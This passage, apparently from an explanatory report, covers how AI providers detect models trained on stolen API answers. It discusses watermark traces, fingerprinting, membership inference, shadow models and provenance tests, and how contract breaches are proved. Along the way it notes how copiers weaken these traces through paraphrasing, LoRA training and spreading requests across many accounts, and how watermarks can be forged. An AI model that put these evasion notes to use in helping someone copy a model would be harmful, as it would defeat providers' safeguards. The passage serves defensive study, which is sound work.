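The trace also depends on how thoroughly the stealer trains its model. In open-access tests on 10,000 tokens, raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) tenfold lowered the p-value from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸. Training only a small set of added weights, a common way to save money, weakened the evidence, giving a p-value of 10⁻¹¹. The size of the source model made almost no difference, with p-values between 10⁻³¹ and 10⁻³³ for models of 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters.

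Later fine-tuning on other text weakens the trace but doesn't remove it. Sander and colleagues took a model with a ρ of 10% and fine-tuned it again on human-written conversations. The open-access p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, still far below the usual thresholds for significance. In a separate experiment, they replaced the other 90% of the original training data with human-written text, and the trace became stronger, with a p-value of 10⁻³². They suspect that human text shares fewer phrases with the watermarked answers than other machine-written text does. Rewriting or filtering the answers before training can also weaken the trace.

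A provider may miss traces of the watermark if it tests the suspect model on the wrong subject or in the wrong language. After training on watermarked English text, the suspect model gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ when tested in English, and p-values from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.008 when tested in four other languages. A provider that doesn't know what the stealer wanted can test several languages or subjects separately and combine the p-values using Fisher's method.

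### Choosing tokens that a student will learn

The green-list scheme adds the same bias to every green token, including tokens that a student model would hardly ever produce. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (February 2026), Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues try to put the bias where training will pick it up. They borrow their method from Antidistillation Sampling, which was meant to make answers poor training material, but use it to make the trace easier to detect.

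The provider doesn't know which model the stealer will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. At each step, the software changes the logit of token t by

λ × q(t) × (G(t) − L)

Here q(t) is the proxy's probability for the token, G(t) is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red, and L is the proxy's total probability for green tokens. The constant λ sets the strength.

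Suppose the proxy gives the red token A a probability of 0.6 and the green tokens B and C probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. L is then 0.4. Before multiplication by λ, the changes are −0.24 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.06 for C. The ordinary scheme would raise B and C equally, but this one raises B three times as much as C and lowers A. When the proxy is almost certain of the next token, all the changes are close to zero, which protects tokens such as the digits in a calculation.

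The formula estimates how much L would rise if the proxy were trained on token t. An exact answer would require a separate calculation through the whole network for every token in the vocabulary, so Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues assume that training moves each token's logit independently of the others. They prove this for the case when only the proxy's last layer is trained. For other models it is an approximation.

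Tests of the new method used school maths problems (GSM8K), open conversations and short programming tasks. For the maths and conversation tests, the source model had 7 billion parameters and the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B. The suspect model was either another copy of Qwen2.5-3B or the unrelated Llama-3.2-3B. When the source model was equally accurate on GSM8K under both schemes, the new method gave a p-value of 0.01 and the green-list scheme gave 0.09.

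Both values look weak beside those from 2024. The suspect models had trained on only 7,473 maths problems, in one pass, using a method that adjusts relatively few weights. The paper also uses a deliberately cautious formula:

p = exp(−2N(g − γ)²)

where g is the observed share of green tokens. For 2,700 green tokens out of 10,000 with γ = 0.25, it gives 0.0003 instead of 0.000002.

A more informative comparison used 100 suspect models for each method and 100 innocent ones. In the hardest setting, the detector had closed access, lacked the training answers and used a proxy unlike the suspect. At a threshold that flagged no innocent models, the new method caught 55% of the suspects and the green-list scheme caught 24%. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

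The detector created its test text by asking the source model the same questions that the suspect's training data contained. A real provider might lack this advantage, because it would have to guess at similar questions if it couldn't identify the firm's accounts.

The improvement also made the source model less accurate. At the strength used in these trials, the model answered about 67% of the maths problems correctly, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting of the same method. Few customers would pay for such a model. Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues expect a provider to mark only the streams of requests that it already suspects. The provider would then have to recognise the campaign first, which is the problem a watermark was supposed to avoid. If it hadn't noticed any of the 500 accounts, it would leave the firm's answers unmarked. Both methods also became less reliable as the marked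 share of the training data fell.

### Quality, certainty and code

A provider can mark its text without favouring any token on average. Aaronson and Kirchner proposed a scheme in 2023, now usually called Gumbel-max, that changes only the source of randomness. The key and the window assign each token v a number R between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

R^(1/p)

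where p is the model's probability for that token. Take three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose their numbers are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. The results are about 0.37, 0.59 and 0.006, so the software picks the second token. Over many keys, it picks each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities say it should. The detector looks for text whose tokens have unusually high values of R.

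Meta's TextSeal, a recent version of this scheme, switches at random between two keys because Gumbel-max with a single key always gives the same answer to the same prompt. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare watermarked and ordinary answers to 6,000 questions in five languages. The judges preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the ordinary one 620 times, and the rest were ties.

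To test for radioactivity, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to maths problems, using some 2,000 to 2,400 reasoning traces for each watermark. Gumbel-max, TextSeal and Google's SynthID all left a clear signal. TextSeal's p-value was about 10⁻¹¹⁰ when the test gave more weight to tokens that the model had found hard to predict. However, this was the easiest possible case, because the detector had open access to the student model and fed it the same traces it had trained on. A provider therefore can't infer from this result how well it could catch an unknown buyer.

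*Leave No TRACE* (2025) adapts the idea to closed access. It scores only the positions where the suspect model is uncertain, because fine-tuning changes a model most where several continuations are about equally plausible. But its prompts come from the watermarked dataset, so it suits a provider that already knows which answers the suspect may have used.

The dependence on uncertainty is a serious problem for the programming example. Under Gumbel-max, an unmarked text of T tokens has an expected score of T, with a standard deviation of √T. A marked text has an expected score of at least

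T + 0.645H

where H is the total entropy of the text in nats. Suppose an 800-token essay has an average entropy of 1 nat per token. Its expected score is at least 516 above that of unmarked text, or 18 standard deviations. If an 800-token program averages 0.1 nats, the guaranteed excess is only 52, or 1.8 standard deviations. A suspect model trained on such programs has correspondingly less of the watermark to learn.

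Fernandez and colleagues had a model rewrite a short Python function with a watermark at three levels of randomness. The first version worked, but its p-value was 0.21, so the watermark was undetectable. The second worked and had a p-value of 0.03. The third had a p-value of 8 × 10⁻¹¹ but no longer ran correctly. Rewriting existing code allows less freedom than writing a new program, but the conflict between a strong mark and working code arises with any watermark when only a few tokens are correct.

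TextSeal did better on this point, though not perfectly. Average scores on two coding tests were 71.2% with the watermark and 73.6% without it, a difference within the variation that Sander, Chang and colleagues saw between repeated runs. On one of the tests, every program that failed only with the watermark was missing a line that loads a standard library.

It is hard to tell whether a single short answer is watermarked, for much the same reason that 1,000 tokens were too few in the binomial example. Short answers are less of a problem when testing a model, because the detector adds up the evidence from many of them.

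### Keeping the key secret

The p-values are meaningful only if the provider chose the key independently of the suspect model. A provider that tried 1,000 keys on a model that was not trained on its answers, and reported only the best result, would probably find a p-value near 0.001. An auditor should ask for proof that the provider fixed its key before the test, such as dated records from the system that watermarked the answers. If the provider changes keys every month, the auditor must also correct for the number of keys tested. With twelve keys, a best p-value of 10⁻⁵ becomes at most 0.00012 after correction.

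A leaked key would show a stealer which tokens to change and let anyone forge the watermark. Forgers may not need the key. *SoK* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that estimate a watermark's rules from many answers, though these work only against certain schemes. If someone put forged text into a public dataset, the test might wrongly flag an honest developer who trained on it.

Forgery is probably a smaller worry than the genuine answers that people post on public websites. As more of that text carries watermarks, more models will pick up a trace even if their developers never bought an answer. To judge whether a suspect's trace is unusual, the provider could compare it with traces in other models trained on web text from the same period.

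### Which providers mark their text

In 2025, Dang and colleagues concluded that watermarks were not ready for commercial language models, mainly because they made answers worse. They noted that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT but decided against using it, partly because users had indicated they might use ChatGPT less.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has changed providers' incentives by requiring them, since 2 August 2026, to mark generated text in a form that machines can detect. Its purpose is to let people recognise AI-generated content, and any help in detecting distillation is a by-product.

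| Provider | What it has announced | Answers sent through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Marks on models launched from 2 August 2026, worldwide, with older models to follow | Included |
| OpenAI | Marks on ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU | Only if the customer turns marking on, for some models |
| Google | SynthID marks on text from the Gemini app and website | Not part of the announcement |

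The details for Anthropic and Google come from Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*, published in August. At that time, Anthropic had not named any model that already carried a watermark. Its help page mentioned no way for customers to opt out, an option that a model stealer would certainly use.

OpenAI announced its plans to watermark ChatGPT text in the EU on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*, the system, called textGrain, leaves a statistical signal in the model's choice of words. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that editing weakened the mark in OpenAI's own tests. API customers anywhere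 can switch textGrain on for certain models, but it is off by default. Someone using the API to steal a model has no reason to switch it on, so textGrain offers OpenAI little protection against this kind of copying, however well it works on ChatGPT.

Even Anthropic's broader plan may not cover the firm's purchases. Search Engine Journal notes that the European Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the duty to mark, and that the code of practice doesn't require watermarks in free-form text shorter than 200 tokens. Anthropic also says that marked content may not always carry a detectable mark. The firm's answers average 800 tokens, but most of those tokens are code. To detect copied programming answers, a provider would have to mark more than the law requires, and code is the hardest kind of text to mark.

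A provider also cannot watermark answers it has already sold. Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude ran from May to July 2026, before the date when Anthropic promised to start watermarking the output of its new models.

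## Testing the suspect model when its source used no watermark

A provider that did not watermark its answers can still test the firm's coding assistant in two ways. It can look for signs that the assistant memorised particular answers, or measure whether the assistant resembles the source model more than one not trained on the provider's answers would.

### Looking for particular answers

The usual way to look for memorised text is membership inference. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how the first model's predictions differ between data it was trained on and data it wasn't.

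With a language model, the detector can measure how far training lowered the loss on a text. Suppose the average loss on one logged program falls from 0.60 nats per token in the firm's base model to 0.45 in the finished assistant, while the loss on another falls from 0.30 to 0.27. The first program is more likely to have been in the training data because its loss fell much further, even though the assistant predicts the second program better.

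Someone has to supply those two programs, and a provider that can't identify the firm's accounts has no list to test. It can't rebuild the list by asking the source model similar questions, because sampling produces new answers that the assistant wasn't trained on. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) found existing methods ineffective for this kind of training data and proposed using the token probabilities in the suspect model's own replies, though this still requires knowing which questions to try.

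The provider could also test each account separately, without linking any of them. Under the earlier assumptions, each of the firm's 500 accounts, with 120 answers, would have an expected z of 1.8. Among 100,000 accounts, about 3,600 innocent ones would score at least that high, along with only half of the firm's. An account with ten times as many answers would have an expected z of 5.8 and stand out. Splitting the purchases across accounts therefore weakens this test, just as it weakens a limit on requests per account.

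Detection also depends on how the stealer trains the model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on the same data in two ways. Its test detected 82.6% of the training texts after full fine-tuning, but only 1.5% after LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights.

### What an innocent model would have done

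Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests often flag texts that merely resemble the training data. They describe a court case in which an auditor accuses a company of training on sensitive data, and the company discredits the auditor by demonstrating such errors. Code is probably especially prone to these errors, since many programmers write nearly the same ten lines to merge two lists.

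Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object to the whole approach in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. A false-alarm rate describes how the suspect model would have behaved if it had not trained on the text, and nobody outside the company can retrain it to find out. Detectors commonly rely instead on texts that the model cannot have seen, such as newer ones, which brings back the problem of differing topics and dates.

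Their remedy is for the owner to make a random choice before releasing the text. A newspaper might add a random nine-digit number to each article. Later it ranks all the possible numbers by the suspect model's loss. If the model didn't train on the article, the real number is equally likely to have any rank, so

false-alarm rate ≤ k / (number of possibilities)

when the newspaper accuses only if the real number is among the k lowest. With a billion possibilities and k = 1,000, the rate is at most one in a million.

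The same reasoning could help a provider, because sampling already involves a random choice. If the suspect model never trained on a logged answer, that answer should rank no better on average than fresh answers to the same prompt. In the earlier example, the relay's accounts received 3 million answers, and the firm used 50,000 of them. Drawing one fresh answer for each of the 3 million would cost about $36,000 at Sonnet 4.5 prices. If the fresh answers vary as much as the logged ones, z falls from 5.8 to about 4.1, but the provider no longer has to guess how innocent models behave. The provider would need the exact version of the source model that wrote the answers, and a logged answer could still have reached an innocent developer if its buyer had posted it online.

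### Training innocent models for comparison

Another solution is to train the missing innocent models. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the source model. They built all their suspects from Llama-3.2-3B, along with 100 comparison models, called shadow models. They trained fifty shadow models to reproduce the source model's reasoning and the other fifty on only the reference answers that came with the questions. Each shadow model was trained on a random half of 500 questions.

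The detector then feeds the source model's reasoning to every model and records how well each one predicts it. For each question, the distilled shadows' scores give one bell curve and the independent shadows' scores give another. The suspect's score on that question contributes

λ = log [ P(score, if distilled) / P(score, if independent) ]

Suppose the distilled shadows average −0.50 on a question and the independent ones −0.60, both with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the suspect scores −0.53. Then λ is 0.8, which means that the score is about 2.2 times as likely for a distilled model. The detector adds up λ over all 500 questions and compares the total with those of the independent shadows:

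p = (1 + number of independent shadows with at least as high a total) / (number of independent shadows + 1)

The test flagged every distilled suspect at the 0.02 level and none of the independent ones. All the models were trained with LoRA, so the test can work despite the weak traces LoRA leaves.

With 50 independent shadows, however, p cannot be lower than 1/51, or just under 0.02. A provider that wanted a p-value of 0.001 would need 999 shadows. The Alpaca team spent $100 or less on fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. At that price, 999 shadows would cost up to about $100,000. Shadows for a large suspect model would cost far more.

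The choice of innocent models is a bigger weakness. The independent shadows learned only from reference answers, but a real innocent developer may well have trained a model, with permission, on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. That model might predict any reasoning model's text better than these shadows do, and the 2% false-alarm rate does not cover that case.

Chen and Du also trained suspects on paraphrased reasoning. With 20 shadows of each kind, the test still flagged every suspect at the 0.05 level, but the suspects' totals moved into the gap between the two groups. Training shadows on paraphrased text restored a clear separation. To do this, however, a detector would have to guess that the stealer had paraphrased, and know the stealer's training procedure and questions.

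### Finding the source without a log

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, need neither the stolen answers nor the stealer's prompts. They ask several possible source models new questions from public collections, then calculate for each answer

score = average loss under an earlier model − average loss under the suspect model

The earlier model should be a relative of the suspect from before the alleged copying, such as the base model that the firm downloaded. The most likely source is the candidate whose answers show the largest drop in loss from the earlier model to the suspect. This comparison is essential because the suspect's loss alone never identified the real source when it was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B.

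In controlled experiments, the method picked the right source from four candidates for all 19 students. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven publicly released models known to have learned from it. In one trial it found the right source after 32 training examples, and it still worked when the students had been trained on mathematics and were tested with programming questions.

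Picking the most likely candidate assumes one of the candidates is the source. To decide whether any distillation happened, Rawat and colleagues require the top candidate to beat the second by more than a threshold on two sets of questions. This stricter test detected 13 of the 19 controlled students. It produced no false positives when the threshold came from other students of the same source models. But when they set the threshold without examples from the true source and then removed that source from the candidates, the test wrongly identified another model as the source in 5 of 19 cases.

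The firm would probably be hard to catch this way, because it bought answers without reasoning traces. The closest match in the experiments is Llama-3.3-70B, the only source that doesn't write out long reasoning. The method ranked it first for all seven of its students, but the stricter test detected only one of the seven. For the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned from its full reasoning, accuracy fell to zero when the detector used only R1's final answers. A provider can use its own hidden traces in such a test, but an outside auditor usually can't.

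The method also needs token probabilities from the suspect model. If the firm's API returns only text, the detector has to compare writing styles. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that overlapping phrases alone did not reliably identify a student model's source, but that students copied the source's grammatical patterns, such as its preferred sequences of nouns, verbs and adjectives. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used such patterns to build a test that can also decline to name a source, and found that the patterns survived later preference training and reinforcement learning. A coding assistant writes less ordinary prose than a general chatbot, so a detector may have little to compare beyond its comments and explanations.

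Huang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.85 for DistillTrace, their test for multimodal models. It caught 33% of distilled models at a false-alarm rate of 1%, using 200 queries that cost less than $0.57 in total. When the suspect's operator changed the model's sampling settings, the detection rate fell to 10%. A provider could use a test this cheap to decide which models to investigate, but it would miss most stealers.

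### Why copied weights are easier to recognise

Tests for copied weights have much better results. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) counts how often two models choose the same next token after random prompts. The test links a suspect to its alleged parent if the suspect agrees with the parent significantly more often than with any of a set of unrelated control models. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the links it reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true links.

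*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests a suspect model using the order in which the developer's model was trained on its texts. The title compares a language model to a palimpsest, a parchment with new writing over erased text, because traces of early training texts remain in the model but those of later texts are slightly stronger. The developer measures how well the suspect predicts each text and correlates the results with the training order. Developers normally shuffle the texts at random, so an independent model should not predict the later ones any better.

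The correlations in the experiments were small, between 0.001 and 0.1. But with a million texts, chance produces correlations of only about 0.001, so one of 0.006 would arise by chance about once in a billion tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, and the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The p-values are valid whatever the training texts were, because the developer itself shuffled them.

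None of this applies to a stealer that starts from another base model. The firm's assistant inherited its weights from the base model the firm downloaded, so a palimpsestic test would find the base model's training order and correctly identify the base model's developer. The 50,000 answers changed the weights a little but did not transfer the traces of the source model's own training. Likewise, the assistant's next tokens after random prompts should mostly resemble those of its base model.

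Huang and colleagues tested seven existing fingerprinting methods on 64 models distilled from a different model's outputs. All seven did about as well as guessing, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, although the best of them had reached 0.98 on a benchmark of modified copies. The models were multimodal, but the reason for the failure applies equally to text.

### How an innocent model can look guilty

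Models can resemble each other without either having copied the other. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied Nikolić and colleagues' test to two Pythia models trained separately on versions of the same data. The two agreed on 79.8% of next tokens, while one agreed with a fine-tuned copy of itself on only 77.1%. The test would have linked the two independent models with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. Nikolić and colleagues warn that shared training data can cause such false positives.

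The source model's text can also reach an innocent developer through the web, as the ShareGPT dialogues did, or through public datasets. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced the published origins of four open releases and found 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps. The fine-tuning data of DR Tulu, an open research assistant, goes back to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through a system called ScholarQA. In several cases, the developers hadn't known about a dependency. The count includes only documented dependencies, so the true number is probably higher.

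A developer who distils one model with permission may also inherit traces of another. *TraceForge* (2026) describes training only on answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, whose terms permit it. Anthropic has alleged that Claude's reasoning helped to train three earlier Qwen versions. If any of that influence reached Qwen3.8-Max, a student model might resemble Claude even though its developer had followed every contract it accepted. Rawat and colleagues leave open which model their method would identify when one model writes the training data and another rewrites it.

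A common ancestor can even lead investigators to accuse the developer whose own model was copied. When Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the closest candidate sources were DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. But their other results suggested that both might have learned from o1, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-OSS may therefore resemble them because all three learned from o1. The researchers treat the result as highly uncertain because they also had no suitable earlier model for comparison and had to use the much older GPT-2 XL.

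A small p-value does not rule out these explanations. The same paper treats unusual characters as a sign of training on o1, which uses them more often than other models do. Three Gemma models from Google, which the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1, also gave statistically significant results. The effect was clearly larger in the four student models that had trained on o1, so its size was better evidence of that training than its statistical significance.

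A model's claims about its origin are weaker evidence than any of these tests. An assistant may introduce itself as Claude because its training data included many web pages where Claude does so, or because its operator told it to use the name. A denial is no better as evidence because, as Yang and colleagues point out, an operator can instruct a model how to answer questions about its origin.

### From training to breach of contract

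To show that the firm broke its contract, the provider must establish both that the firm's assistant learned from the source model's answers and how the firm got them.

| Claim | Evidence | Does it need account evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant learned from the source model's text, directly or through another model | A comparison with suitable innocent models | No |
| It learned from particular logged answers | A membership test on a list fixed in advance | Usually, to make the list |
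| The firm got those answers from the accounts in the log, not from a website or data vendor | Purchase records or the firm's training files | Yes, unless the firm's own records show it |
| The firm controlled those accounts, or someone else used them on its behalf | Payment, network and company records | Yes |
| The firm's agreement forbade this use | The terms in force, with any permission or exception | Yes, to show who accepted them |

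The second link can support the third. If the assistant learned from answers sent to 480 accounts that the provider had already connected, those answers probably didn't come from a public website, unless most of the account holders posted them. They could still have come from a relay that sold the data, so the provider would still need evidence of who ran the accounts.

Even when a test correctly shows that one model learned from another, the developer may have done nothing improper. Rawat and colleagues found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had learned from DeepSeek-R1, which came out two months earlier. If it had, R1's licence allowed it. If a developer bought transcripts without accepting any terms, the provider would need a legal claim other than breach of contract, however strong its evidence about the model.
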